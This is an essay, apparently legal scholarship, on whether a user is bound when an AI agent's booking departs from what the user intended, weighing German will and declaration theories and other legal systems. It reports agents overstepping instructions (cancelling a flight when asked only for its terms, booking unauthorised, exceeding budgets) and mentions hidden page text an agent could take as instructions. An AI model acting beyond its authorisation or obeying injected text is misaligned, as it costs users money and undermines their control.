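# When an AI agent's commitment differs from what its user intended

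## What can go wrong between an instruction and a commitment?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person by operating websites, applications or a telephone. Many of these tasks end in a legal commitment, such as a hotel reservation, an airline ticket or a sale at a negotiated price. Sometimes the commitment isn't what the person wanted. Private law, the body of rules on dealings between people and firms, has long dealt with such mismatches, because people misspeak, mishear one another and send messengers who get the order wrong. A newer question is how well these rules work when the messenger is a language model. Most of the issues can be shown with a small invented case.

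A user tells an agent, "Book me a room in Frankfurt for the trade fair, 10 to 12 March, up to €400." The agent books a non-refundable room for a total of €380. The room is in Frankfurt (Oder), a town on the Polish border, but the fair is in Frankfurt am Main, nearly 500 kilometres to the south-west.

Three parties have a stake in this booking. The user is the person or firm the agent acts for. The provider is the company that supplies the agent. The hotel is the counterparty, the person or firm that receives the agent's commitment.

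### From the user's wish to the hotel's register

Between what the user wanted and what the hotel wrote down lie five links:

1. The user's inner intent, which is what the user in fact wants: a bed within easy reach of the fair.
2. The instruction. One typed sentence carries part of that wish. It mentions the fair and leaves out the river.
3. The agent's reading of the instruction. Somewhere here "Frankfurt" turned into Frankfurt (Oder).
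4. The agent's message to the hotel, in this case a booking form with two dates, a name and a card. The trade fair does not appear on it.
5. The counterparty's understanding. The hotel takes the form as an order for one of its rooms for two nights, which is what the form states.

The hotel received the message intact and understood it correctly. The error happened earlier, where the hotel couldn't see it. The case is awkward because the user never wanted this room and the hotel had no reason to suspect that.

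### Six failures

The earliest failure is a mistake by the user. A user who wants March may type May, and even a perfect agent will then book the wrong dates. A user may also mean March and type March, but be wrong about when the fair takes place. In that case the instruction matches the intent, but the intent rests on a false belief. The distinction matters because some legal systems treat slips more generously than false beliefs.

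Instructions can also be ambiguous or incomplete. Two German towns are named Frankfurt. The €400 could be a limit per night or for the whole stay, though the booking, at €380 in total, happens to satisfy both. The user wrote nothing about refunds. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) considers a more ambitious instruction, to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, and asks whether the agent may use any platform, what limits the user left unstated, and when the agent must return to the user for consent. Longer instructions would help only a little, because nobody can list everything they take for granted.

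Agents can fill such gaps well. Fintech Brain Food's *You know that thing we did?* describes how its writer told Instinct, a start-up's personal assistant that works by text and voice message, to move "that thing" back 90 minutes. He reports that it understood exactly what he meant. It had booked a family lunch for him a few days earlier. Even "back" is unclear, since some people use it to mean earlier and others later. This is one anecdote from an admirer, so it shows that an agent can draw on context, but not how often it guesses right.

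An agent can also misread a clear instruction. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) reports that one user asked Instinct for the cancellation terms of a flight and it cancelled the flight, and that a man in Los Angeles paid a $200 fee over a restaurant booking he had not authorised. Both accounts come from users' posts on X and don't show how often such errors happen. If the first is accurate, the wording was not to blame, because no sensible reader would take a question about cancellation for an order to cancel. The restaurant booking is stranger, since the agent seems to have acted without any instruction.

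The Frankfurt booking is a close case. The provider will call the instruction ambiguous because the user did not say which town. The user will answer that the words "for the trade fair" settled the matter. The user has the better argument, because a human assistant who knew nothing about German trade fairs would have looked up the venue before paying for a nonrefundable room. Still, the case shows that clarity depends on how much context a reader can reasonably be expected to use, as well as on the words themselves. The term "misreading" means that the agent acts on an instruction in a sense the user did not intend, whether or not the instruction was clear.

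An agent can read the instruction correctly and still make the wrong booking, for example if it searches for a room in Frankfurt am Main and relies on a directory that lists the hotel under the wrong city. False data can also come from the language model itself, which may produce a plausible hotel or address that does not exist. *AI can plan your dream event* (Konsel-Taylor, 2026), an opinion piece, cites a survey by the firm Greetwell in which one in six travellers who had used AI recommendations had been sent to a place or activity that did not exist. That figure is for recommendations, and an agent that has to complete a reservation will usually fail if the hotel does not exist. It can still book a real hotel that has a false address in its data.

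A message can also change on its way. If the agent enters 10/03 for 10 March, a booking system that puts the month first records 3 October. Phone bookings carry a similar risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* that Instinct's agent has its own phone line and rings businesses directly, so someone at a noisy front desk may write down the wrong night.

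In the sixth case the counterparty misleads the agent. The hotel in Frankfurt (Oder) might advertise itself as five minutes from the Frankfurt fair. It might also add text to its web page that is invisible to human visitors but that an agent processes as an instruction. Deceptive listings, which fool people as well as software, are common enough to have drawn official attention. Konsel-Taylor notes that the European Commission began to investigate Booking.com in October 2026 over seemingly fake listings, and that officials cited a Dutch consumer report with 1,072 fraud notifications in the first part of the year, a tenfold increase. The agent makes the same wrong booking whether a directory was careless or a hotel lied, but the legal difference is large, because a party that caused the error has a poor claim to hold the other side to the bargain.

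The user sees only a confirmation e-mail, which looks the same whether the agent misread the instruction, trusted a bad directory or believed a false advertisement. Telling these cases apart requires a record of what the agent read and did, and the provider normally has that record.

### Declaration, contract and avoidance

Three legal notions are needed to see what the user can do about the room. A declaration is words or conduct that show an intention to enter a legal commitment. Pressing a button marked "book and pay" is a declaration, but asking a hotel for its prices is not. A contract forms when the declarations of two parties match, normally an offer from one and an acceptance from the other. In the Frankfurt case, the booking form is most naturally the offer and the hotel's confirmation the acceptance. The user's typed sentence is neither, because it went to the agent and the hotel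 never saw it. This matters a good deal if, as one school of legal thought holds, a declaration binds its maker to what the recipient could reasonably take it to mean, not to what the maker had in mind.

Avoidance means undoing a contract or a declaration because of a defect such as a mistake, usually as though it had never existed. Cancellation, by contrast, uses a right that the contract itself grants. A guest who books a non-refundable rate gives up the right to cancel and get the money back, so avoidance is the main way out remaining for the user in the example. Hotels have good reason to want avoidance kept narrow, because a guest who could avoid any booking by pointing to an unspoken wish would have a refundable room at the non-refundable price.

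### Two legal relations

The user has separate legal relationships with the hotel and the agent's provider. The user and the hotel may disagree about whether there is a valid contract for the room and whether the user can avoid it. The provider's terms of use are the starting point for deciding whether the agent's service was defective and whether the provider owes the user compensation. The hotel and the provider usually have no contract with each other.

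Each of these relations can have a different outcome. The user may owe the hotel €380 and have a good claim against the provider for the same sum. The user may owe the hotel and have no claim, because the provider's terms validly exclude it. Or the user may avoid the booking and leave the hotel with an empty room that it could have let to someone else, which raises the question of who compensates the hotel.

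A second invented case brings out the separation well. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent that plans a family holiday on a budget of $5,000. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that quietly drops the checked bags. The agent had permission for every payment, and every merchant delivered what it ordered. The merchants can say with some justice that they did their part; the family's complaint is mainly about the agent. (The bank that issued the card is a further party, and Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that banks regard such purchases as authorised.)

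Wagman names five parties who could bear the loss: the user, for having been unclear; the provider, because its model got the instruction wrong; a merchant whose own agent bargained the family down; the platform that ranked the offers; and the firm that processed the payment. If the family sued tomorrow, courts would have to apply their general rules on contracts, mistakes and defective services, so Wagman's claim that no rule decides among these parties today goes too far as a statement about the law at large. But there is no rule made for the family's case, and it is uncertain what the general rules would yield.

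### A purchase that nobody chose

Machines have long taken part in contracts without causing much trouble of this kind. A vending machine's owner fills the slots and sets the prices, and so decides in advance every sale the machine can make; the customer only picks one. The owner of a fixed trading program does not know which trades it will make, but somebody wrote the rule that produces them, and anyone with the code and the market data can work out afterwards why it sold when it did. Some shopping tools also act on decisions made in advance. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports a test of an Amazon tool that watched a product's price and bought it once the price had dropped low enough, so the product and rough price were settled before the tool did anything.

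With a language-model agent, that tie to an earlier human choice is missing. The user set a goal, and the provider supplied a general-purpose model without writing any rule about towns called Frankfurt. The agent worked out the search, comparison and booking as it went along, and on another run the same instruction might well have produced a room in the right city. Kolt draws the contrast as one between copilots, which produce content on request, and autopilots, which plan and act towards open-ended goals with limited human oversight. A judge looking for the intention behind the booking will have difficulty because no human ever intended to rent a room in Frankfurt (Oder) for this user. The user wanted something else, and the provider did not know about the trip.

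When an employer sends an employee to book a room, the employee chooses the hotel, so there is a person who formed an intention, can testify to it and owes duties to the employer. An AI agent's booking involves no such intermediary, but many agents stop and ask the user before paying. A user who sees "Frankfurt (Oder)" on the screen and confirms with a fingerprint has chosen that room, if carelessly. For now, this is how ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service for agents, works. It requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The difficulty is greatest with agents that commit the user without showing the result first.

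### How much agents buy in late 2026

Agents that complete bookings are on the market and well funded. Instinct, whose assistant plans trips, books reservations and orders groceries, raised $1 billion in September 2026 at a $10 billion valuation. Constantin names Meta's Muse, which books, buys and negotiates, as Instinct's closest rival.

Agents still make only a tiny share of actual purchases. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that more than half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy on Black Friday 2026, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150. Larger figures tend to measure something else. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites rose 91 per cent in a year, but it counts people who click on a link, and they can still read the page before paying. Shopping figures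 may also understate what agents do elsewhere. A count of Black Friday orders probably leaves out restaurant and hotel bookings, which assistants like Instinct's offer to arrange.

Sellers are also keeping the number down. United Airlines has banned agents from booking flights for customers, which *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) discusses from the traveller's side. Amazon moved almost immediately to block Muse from shopping on its site, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). Steele also quotes OpenAI as expecting that users will eventually delegate purchases entirely, within spending limits, categories or periods they set beforehand. Such limits would not have helped the user in the example, because the agent booked a hotel room for less than €400 on the right dates.

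That user now has a paid room in the wrong Frankfurt and first needs to know whether the contract with the hotel is binding. Who should pay for the error is a separate question, because even if the hotel is entitled to its money, the provider may be the one who should bear the cost. To avoid repeating the error, the provider also has to work out how to build an agent that recognizes when "Frankfurt" is ambiguous.

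## Does a declaration mean what was intended or what was said?

The user clearly wanted a bed near the fair in Frankfurt am Main, but the hotel in Frankfurt (Oder) received a clear booking form. Whether they have a contract depends on whether the wish or the form counts. German jurists debated this question in the nineteenth century, and their positions still cover most of the possible answers. Supporters of will theory held that a declaration binds because, and only as far as, it expresses its maker's inner intent. Supporters of declaration theory held that it binds according to what its recipient could reasonably take it to mean.

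*A Framework for AI-Made Mistakes in German and English Contract Law* (Ismayilzada, 2024) traces the problem back to ancient Rome, long before the German dispute. At first, only the declaration counted there, even if it failed to reflect what the parties wanted. As trade grew, the Romans developed four contracts that rested on consent, including sale and hire. Their jurists then had to decide what became of a sale when the buyer and seller had different things in mind.

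### Will theory

Friedrich Carl von Savigny (1779–1861), the dominant German legal scholar of his century, gave will theory its classic form. In the third volume of his *System des heutigen römischen Rechts* (1840), he argued that only the will really matters, and that people need an outward sign of it only because it is invisible. He applied this idea to legacies in a passage reprinted in Universität Trier's *Savignys Lehre von der Auflage (modus)*. Suppose a testator leaves someone money and mentions a monument that the recipient is to build. If the monument is a condition, the recipient gets nothing until it stands. If it is only a burden on the gift, the recipient gets the money first, after giving security, but still has to build the monument. Latin used *si* for a condition and *ut** for a burden, but testators did not use the words strictly. Savigny therefore called the words "uncertain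 guides" and wanted the judge to work out the true intention from the circumstances.

Will theory is easier to defend for legacies than for contracts. The recipient of a legacy has usually paid nothing for it, so a judge who follows what the testator meant rather than what he wrote does little harm to anyone who relied on the writing. Bernhard Windscheid, who defended the theory in the 1870s against a growing number of critics, still defined any legal transaction, including a contract, as a private declaration of will aimed at producing a legal effect.

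The argument for the theory is based on freedom of choice. People owe the price of a hotel room because they chose to rent it, whereas they owe taxes regardless of what they choose. If a court enforces a contract that someone never chose, it can't justify its judgment by pointing to that person's choice.

The theory runs into trouble with people who lie. Suppose a seller accepts an offer while secretly resolving not to be bound. Under a strict reading there is no sale, because he has no will to sell, so he could wait to see how prices moved before revealing his real intention. Even supporters of the theory refused to let him rely on his secret. But if the reason is that others must be able to trust what he says, it applies equally to an honest seller who writes 10 where he meant 100, since a buyer who relied on either seller's words is just as disappointed. Rudolf von Jhering had already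 proposed in 1861 that a party whose fault makes a contract void should at least compensate the other, conceding that the will alone could not settle every question of liability.

### Declaration theory

Erich Danz, a professor in Jena who also sat as an appeal judge, took the opposing view in *Die Auslegung der Rechtsgeschäfte* (1897). In his view, inner will is not part of the concept of a legal transaction and does not influence its effect; it matters only when somebody wants a court to treat the transaction as invalid. He compared contracts to statutes. The state authorises private people to make rules for themselves, and a rule comes into existence when they declare it. A judge interpreting a contract should not look for the parties' private intentions, just as a judge interpreting a statute does not look for those of the legislators.

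Danz also argued on practical grounds that a judge who looks for the parties' common inner intent is likely to find none, because their wills already diverge whenever a court has to interpret their contract. He wanted judges to use the parties' words, their negotiations, the customs of their trade and some knowledge of ordinary life to help the parties reach their economic aims, rather than read contracts literally.

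The view that what people had in mind is irrelevant to interpretation has trouble with a famous German case. Neuner's *Was ist eine Willenserklärung?* recounts how two parties agreed on a sale of "Haakjöringsköd", which both took to mean whale meat, although the Norwegian word means shark meat. An outsider with a dictionary would say that they had contracted for shark meat. Yet they understood each other perfectly, and forcing shark meat on them would protect nobody. Danz did allow for agreement between the parties on the sense of their words, but once a judge takes account of such an agreement, it is hard to maintain that what they had in mind is irrelevant.

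### Declarations as acts, and liability for trust

In a 1930 book, Karl Larenz argued that a declaration is an act that puts a rule into force, whereas both camps had tended to treat it as a report of the speaker's will. A tenant who writes "I hereby give notice" is ending the tenancy, if the notice is valid, rather than informing the landlord about a state of mind. On this view the act consists of both the will and the declaration, so it makes little sense to ask which of them is binding. When the tenant's words differ from what the tenant meant, Larenz asked what the recipient could take the words to mean and whether the tenant could fairly be held responsible for that meaning.

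Werner Flume also saw the declaration as an act that sets a rule, but he put more weight on the freedom of the person acting. Koos (2021) reports in *Machine Acting and Contract Law* that Flume held a private agreement to be valid because the law recognises it and, above all, because the law recognises that human beings determine their own affairs. This view explains the liar and the whale meat rather well. The liar knowingly performed the act of accepting, whatever he told himself, and the two meat traders set a rule about whale meat, using a word in their own private sense. The view helps less with someone who did not know he was performing a legal act.

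In his 1971 book on reliance liability, Claus-Wilhelm Canaris based ordinary contracts on self-determination and recognized a separate liability for trust that a person has created in others. Someone who unknowingly gives the impression of making a declaration has not exercised self-determination, so there is no contract to enforce. That person may still owe the other side its reliance loss, meaning what it lost by trusting the impression, such as the cost of a wasted journey. Canaris went further only in special situations, where he would put the other side in the position it would have had if the impression had been true.

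This view is attractive because it matches the remedy to the wrong. If someone was harmed by trusting another person, the natural remedy is to repair the damage that the trust caused. Canaris did not base contract law as a whole on reliance, which would be a poor foundation because an ordinary contract binds before anyone has relied on it. His difficulty lies at the border between the two liabilities. A person who signs an order for 100 bottles of wine believing it says 10 has made a declaration, but a person who signs the same sheet believing it is a birthday card has not. The wine merchant sees the same signed order in both cases and may wonder why his rights should differ.

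### How the German Civil Code divides the ground

The German Civil Code, in force since 1900, adopts neither theory whole. Under § 116, a secret reservation does not void a declaration, so the lying seller has to deliver, unless the recipient knew of the reservation and therefore had no reason to trust the declaration. Under § 133, judges must look for the real will and not cling to the literal sense of an expression, which resembles Savigny's view. But under § 157 they must interpret contracts as good faith requires, with regard to common practice, which points to how other people would understand them. Neuner regards the old dispute as largely overtaken, because the code regulates the consequences of a defective will in detail and to that extent refutes both extreme theories.

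According to Neuner, whether a judge follows the speaker's real intention or the reasonable understanding of the words depends on who needs protection. A last will usually has no recipient who relies on it, so the testator's actual purpose decides. If a recipient understands what the speaker means, that meaning also prevails, even if the words ordinarily mean something else. In Neuner's example, a subscriber cancels the journal *Jura* but subscribes only to *JuS*, and the dealer must realise that *JuS* is meant. The United Nations sales convention has a similar rule for cases in which the other side knew the speaker's intent or could not have been unaware of it.

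The reasonable understanding of a declaration applies only if the recipient does not recognise its real meaning, and it differs from a literal understanding. Neuner describes a website that offers a "free download" in bold type and adds a price of €0.49 a minute in small print. A visitor who clicks "Yes, continue!" has not agreed to pay, because an honest operator could only take the click as a wish to go on using the site for free. If a declaration remains ambiguous after every attempt at interpretation, it is void. In the textbook example, a hotel guest orders "two rooms with three beds", and nobody can tell whether that means three beds or six.

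The user's instruction to the agent resembles the order for three beds, since "Frankfurt" on its own could mean either of two towns. But the hotel never saw that instruction. It received a form for a room in its own building, which is about as unambiguous as an order can be, so the rule on hopeless ambiguity does not help the user.

### What must go on in the declarant's mind?

Interpretation determines the outer side of a declaration. Traditional German doctrine divides the inner side into three mental elements. The will to act (*Handlungswille*) is the will to do anything at all, such as raise an arm or press a key. Awareness of declaring (*Erklärungsbewusstsein*) is knowing that the act will count as a legal declaration of some kind. The intent to make a particular transaction (*Geschäftswille*) concerns specific content, such as buying ten bottles at eight euros each.

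Most authors say that without a will to act there is no declaration, only the appearance of one, so a person who faints over a keyboard and sends an order has not ordered anything. Neuner agrees with the result but rejects the explanation. For him the question is whether people could control what they did, which the code already covers in its rule on unconsciousness and temporary mental disturbance (§ 105). It should make no difference whether a mouse click comes from a fainting fit or an epileptic seizure. He adds that willed movement proves little about communication. Someone who waves away a mosquito at an auction intends to move his hand, but a court can't infer from that whether he meant to bid.

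A declaration does not require intent to make the particular transaction. Under the code, a declaration made by a slip of the pen takes effect, and the mistaken party may undo it. If that intent were necessary, the contract would be void from the start. The remaining element, awareness of making a declaration, is disputed.

The Trier wine auction is an invented case that generations of German students have studied. A visitor to a wine auction in Trier, unaware of the local custom, waves to a friend across the room. The auctioneer takes the raised hand for a bid and brings down the hammer. The visitor raised his arm on purpose, so he had the will to act, but he was not aware of declaring anything and did not intend to buy that wine.

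A strict will theorist would say the visitor bought no wine and owes nothing. A strict declaration theorist would make him pay, because a raised hand at an auction is a bid. Canaris would find no purchase but ask whether the visitor should compensate the auctioneer's side for relying on his gesture. Each answer is defensible, and Germany's highest civil court avoided choosing among them until 1984.

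### The savings bank's letter

The choice arose in a case about a savings bank. On 8 September 1981 the bank wrote to a manufacturer of steel buildings that it had "taken up" a directly enforceable security of 150,000 DM in favour of the firm SVG, a customer of the manufacturer, and asked how much SVG owed. The manufacturer replied that it was pleased and put the debt at about 236,000 DM. The bank then denied having given any security. It later explained that its branch had wrongly believed a guarantee was already in place. SVG did not pay, and the manufacturer sued the bank.

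In its *Sparkassen-decision* (1984, BGHZ 91, 324), the Bundesgerichtshof assumed in the bank's favour that its staff had only wanted to pass on a fact and were unaware of declaring anything. It still held the bank to the guarantee. Its main argument compared a person who says "buy" while thinking of a sale with one who uses the usual words of a purchase without thinking of a purchase at all. The code lets the first person either undo the declaration or stand by it. The court considered the two to be in much the same position and saw no reason to deny that choice to the second, who may find the bargain a good one and prefer to keep it.

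The judges also considered the objection that nobody can determine his own affairs without knowing that he is doing so. They answered that the code also protects the recipient's trust, and that a person's power to undo the declaration sufficiently respects his self-determination. But they held that unintended conduct counts as a declaration only if the person, using ordinary care, could have recognised that others might understand it that way and could have prevented this. The bank easily met this test because its letter named the creditor, the debtor and the amount, and a bank has to expect a creditor to read such a letter as a guarantee.

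The bank still lost because it used its power of avoidance too late. It learned of the misunderstanding on 21 September. In its letter of 24 September, it denied the guarantee but did not mention any lack of intention, so the letter did not count as avoidance. Its letter of 6 October did count, but by then 15 days had passed, and the bank had no excuse for waiting because it had plainly made up its mind by 24 September.

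If the judges had followed Canaris, the manufacturer could have claimed at most its reliance loss, and according to the bank nobody had shown any. The dispute over awareness of declaring was therefore worth 150,000 DM, but the judges probably didn't need to resolve it. The bank wrote that it had taken up a security, which can be read as a report of something already done. Canaris read it that way, and Neuner uses the same words as an example of a pure statement of fact. On that reading, the letter lacked the outer side of a declaration, so the bank's state of mind didn't matter. The bank had not contested the manufacturer's reading before the Bundesgerichtshof, so the judges took it as given.

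Under the decision, the visitor in Trier has probably bought the wine, because anyone in an auction room should expect that a raised hand may be taken as a bid. He can cancel the purchase if he acts quickly, but he must compensate those who relied on the bid. That result is sensible, and the comparison between the two kinds of confusion is persuasive. However, the choice whether to cancel helps little if people don't know they have it, and even a bank lost it within about two weeks.

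### France, the Netherlands and England

Other legal systems start from different principles but mostly reach similar results. Under article 1188 of the French Civil Code, a judge interprets a contract according to the parties' common intention rather than the literal sense of its terms. If the judge cannot discover that intention, the contract is given the meaning that a reasonable person would give it in the same situation. The first rule gives priority to what the parties intended, so a French court would have no difficulty with the whale meat case. But if Danz was right that litigants rarely share an intention, courts will probably often have to rely on the second rule.

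The Dutch code sets out the two theories in separate articles. Under article 3:33, a legal act requires an intention to produce a legal effect and a declaration that reveals this intention. Under article 3:35, a person who lacked that intention cannot rely on its absence against someone who reasonably understood the person's declaration or conduct as addressed to him with a certain meaning. Article 3:33 is the rule and article 3:35 is an exception that protects the other party's justified trust, though the exception matters more in disputes between strangers.

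English lawyers never developed a general concept of the declaration of will. According to TransLegal's *Comparative law notes*, common lawyers analyse the intent to be bound by a contract and the intent behind a testament separately, and translators of the German term have to use coinages such as "declaration of intent". For contracts, English courts apply an objective test, usually citing *Smith v Hughes* (1871). In that case, a farmer offered oats to a racehorse trainer and showed him a sample. The trainer bought them believing they were old oats, and refused to take them when he discovered they were new. Mr Justice Blackburn stated that if someone behaves so that a reasonable person would believe he is agreeing to the other party's terms, and the other party contracts in that belief, he is bound as if he had intended to agree, whatever his real intention. The court ordered a new trial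 because the jury might have thought the trainer's private mistake about the age of the oats was enough to free him from the contract.

In all these systems, the hotel in Frankfurt (Oder) would probably start with a strong case, because it understood the form as any hotel would. The systems differ more in whether the declarant can then escape the contract. In Germany, the declarant can avoid it but may have to compensate the other side for its reliance loss. In England and the Netherlands, the declarant usually remains bound if the other side neither noticed the mistake nor should have noticed it.

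### The wrong Frankfurt under each theory

A strict will theorist would say that the user owes nothing, because the user wanted a bed near the fair and this room is hundreds of kilometres away. But if the agent had chosen a pleasant hotel across the road from the fair, the user would not have been thinking of that hotel either. If the user must have intended the particular room, that booking is void too, and the hotel could give the room to someone else. To avoid this, a will theorist has to accept a general intent, something like "any suitable room near the fair for up to €400", which covers the good booking but not the bad one. This fits most people's sense of what the user and the agent agreed, but the hotel cannot see the limits of the user's intent.

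Declaration theory has the opposite strengths. It easily accounts for the hotel's position, but it explains less well why this particular user should answer for a form he neither wrote nor saw. The form names a hotel, two nights and a price, so he must pay €380 unless there is a ground for avoidance. Danz wanted judges to support the economic purpose of a contract, but the form doesn't mention the fair, so even a generous judge could hardly read it into the contract.

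For Larenz and Flume, the act is what counts, but here it is hard to say what the user did. He typed a sentence and sent it to software. Koos examines the idea that such a user makes an "anticipated" declaration, which the machine carries out later, as a vending machine carries out the will of the owner who filled it. He accepts this idea as long as some human determination remains in the process, but thinks it fails once the AI decides independently of human influence. The Frankfurt agent falls between these two cases, because the user fixed the dates, the maximum price and the purpose, while the agent picked the hotel and, as it turned out, the town.

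Koos argues that the agent's own intent could not fill the gap either. He accepts that an AI system may pursue goals strategically, but he denies that software can wish or desire, because that takes a will. Readers who think that a sufficiently capable system might have something like desires will find this too quick. But his legal point holds even if they are right, because contractual freedom exists for people who govern their own lives. A hotel booking that the software "wanted" would still not be an exercise of the user's freedom.

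Someone who thinks in terms of reliance would look at what the hotel lost by trusting the form. That may be the full €380 if it turned away another guest, but almost nothing if half its rooms stood empty on those nights. Canaris himself would probably not treat the case this way, because the user, unlike the visitor in Trier, knew that a binding booking would result.

The most important fact about the user's mental state is that he knew a legal declaration would follow from his instruction, though not when or to whom. He also sent the instruction on purpose. He lacked only the intent to rent this room, and German law does not require that intent for a declaration to take effect. The Bundesgerichtshof has held a bank to a guarantee that its staff never knew they were giving, so a user who asked for a booking has little hope of showing that he declared nothing. His mistake resembles that of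 a buyer who writes the wrong number, and his remedy, if he has one, is avoidance.

The flight that Instinct's agent reportedly cancelled after its user asked about the cancellation terms is a different case. A user who asks for information is not aware of declaring anything, like the visitor who waves to a friend. The outcome then depends on the limit set in 1984, which is whether the user could have foreseen, with ordinary care, that the airline would receive a cancellation. The user will say no, having only asked a question. The airline may answer that everybody knows agents make mistakes and that a careful person would not connect one to a live booking. If courts generally accept that answer, the limit will protect hardly any users of agents, because having an agent would itself count as careless. It would be better to ask what the particular user had reason to expect from this agent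 and this instruction.

### Is a general wish to contract enough?

Some writers doubt that a general wish can support a contract. The American legal scholar Lauren Henry Scholz, quoted by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not amount to "the level of objectively manifested intent necessary to ground a contractual promise". The reasoning is that a promise must commit a person to something, and an owner who tells a program to make money has committed himself to nothing in particular. All the content of the later promise comes from the program. Kolt's example, an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million, is similarly vague.

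Scholz proposes that the law treat algorithms as "constructive agents" of the companies that use them, so that rules made for human representatives can supply the link that the instruction cannot. She objects to one explanation of why such contracts bind, but does not conclude that they should fail. People who cite her objection as a reason to release users from unwelcome purchases therefore take it further than she does.

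If intent must be objectively manifested, the natural audience is the counterparty, and the hotel saw a precise order. It could not see that the user's message to the agent was vague, just as the farmer could not see the trainer's thoughts about old oats. Scholz's objection is stronger where the counterparty knows how loose the instruction was, but a hotel can't learn that from an ordinary booking form.

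Another scholar, Oliver, thinks the search for intent is unnecessary. On his account, which Gilbert + Tobin also reports, a person who sets up an AI program to make contracts makes an open offer to contract on whatever terms the program offers. The user does not know the terms in advance but has a definite intention to be bound by them. Courts would then not need expensive inquiries into what a program intended or believed.

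The open offer suits a shop whose chatbot quotes prices to the public, but it fits the Frankfurt user poorly. The hotel doesn't know that he has set up an agent, so his doing so can hardly communicate an offer to it. And someone who writes "up to €400" has not agreed to whatever terms the agent finds. Gilbert + Tobin cites a study in which agents shopping for phones paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget about 10 per cent of the time, and nearly 20 per cent when the budget was in the middle range. It may be right to hold users responsible for such purchases, but not on the ground that they offered to make them.

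A more modest reply to Scholz is that people routinely bind themselves without knowing the details. A diner orders the set menu without asking what is in it, and a collector authorises a dealer to buy "something good" at a sale. Ismayilzada considers an older model, the document signed in blank. Someone who signs an empty form and gives it to another person to complete wants in general to be bound but doesn't know the particulars. German courts will generally hold the signer to the completed form if the person who receives it had no reason to suspect that it departs from what the signer wanted. Lawyers accepted this long before computers, which shows that a contract never required intent to make a specific transaction.

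A general wish should also be enough because, if vagueness prevented a contract from arising, the user could keep every booking that turned out well and disown the rest by pointing to his own loose wording. Hotels would bear the risk of instructions they cannot read, and users would have an incentive to write vaguer ones. A court should instead weigh the user's missing intent against the hotel's trust when it decides whether he may undo the booking and on what terms.

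The comparison with a blank form does not fully settle the question, because a signer normally entrusts the signed form to a person, who then fills it in. Here the user signed nothing, and a program chose the words and sent them to a hotel the user had never heard of.

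## Whose declaration is it when an AI agent makes it?

Only persons can be parties to a contract. Private law counts human beings and organisations such as companies as persons, but not software, so the booking in Frankfurt (Oder) is either somebody else's declaration or no declaration at all. Most lawyers want to treat it as the user's. They disagree about why, and the reason matters most when an agent does something its user never asked for. They have compared the agent to a tool, a messenger, a representative, and a person who fills in a blank form the user has already signed.

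### The agent as a tool

According to Kern's *From Code to Consent*, the prevailing opinion in Germany is that an AI agent is a tool and its message is the user's own declaration, much as a typed letter is the declaration of the person who typed it. Supporters argue that people who put an AI system into operation show a general intention to make contracts through it, and that this intention covers everything the system does. On this view, a seller can hold a buyer to any message from the buyer's system that looks like the buyer's declaration.

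The more the machine decides, the harder it is to treat its declaration as the user's own. Wenger and Oehri (2018), in *Künstliche Intelligenz als Herausforderung für das Obligationenrecht*, a study of Swiss law, explain that this approach works for an ordering program with fixed parameters, because the user can predict what the program will declare. The user of an electronic agent cannot foresee when it will make a declaration, to whom, or with what content. The German jurist Kai Cornelius has nevertheless argued that the user is still making his own declaration, just through a longer process. On his account, the user knows that the agent will stay within the limits he set, however wide they are, so his general will covers the result.

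Michael Kianicka, who wrote a book on declarations by electronic agents, disagrees. In his view, a general will produces only the appearance of a declaration and cannot extend to a particular contract that nobody could foresee. If it could, a court might attribute almost any contract to the user, and little would remain of the idea that people bind themselves by their own choice.

Cornelius's argument also fails when an agent breaks a limit, since a user who allows €400 has not accepted a room for €900. A supporter of the tool view then needs another argument, for example that people who use machines in their dealings with others should bear the risk of a malfunction. That argument is sound, but it concerns risk and has little to do with what the user wanted. If it is added to the tool view, the contract binds the user even if the agent ignored the instruction, and the user has to rely on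 the rules on mistake to get out of it.

### The agent as a messenger

A messenger carries someone else's declaration without shaping its content. If the messenger garbles it by accident, German law holds the sender to the garbled version but lets the sender avoid it (§ 120 of the Civil Code, which also covers technical means of transmission). If the messenger changes it on purpose, most German legal writers say the sender has declared nothing.

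That distinction is hard to apply to a language model. Suppose an agent with a €400 limit finds every hotel in that range full and books one for €450 because the fair seems important. It had a reason to depart from the instruction, so the change looks deliberate. Yet few lawyers would want the hotel's rights to depend on whether a program acted on purpose.

Wenger and Oehri reject the comparison with a messenger altogether, because an agent helps to write the declaration. They are right about the Frankfurt booking, since the user never gave the agent an order for a particular room to pass on. The comparison works better when the user has already chosen the hotel, the nights and the rate. If the agent then enters the date in the wrong format, it has done roughly what a careless messenger does.

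### The agent as a representative

A representative makes his own declaration in another person's name, and the contract binds that other person, the principal. This fits an AI agent's work fairly well, since a representative may choose the hotel. But Wenger and Oehri point out that under Swiss law a representative has to be a person and capable of judgement, and that software is neither.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, advise against applying the law of agency directly to AI agents, although American lawyers also call a representative an "agent". They quote the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, under which principal and agent must both consent to the relationship. The law then controls human agents through duties such as loyalty, and through the principal's power to end the relationship. Desai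 and Riedl do not think such incentives and penalties are the way to manage software. They would use agency law as a list of harms to prevent by technical means, such as restrictions in the interfaces through which programs deal with online shops. This may be useful to engineers, but it does not settle who owes the hotel €380.

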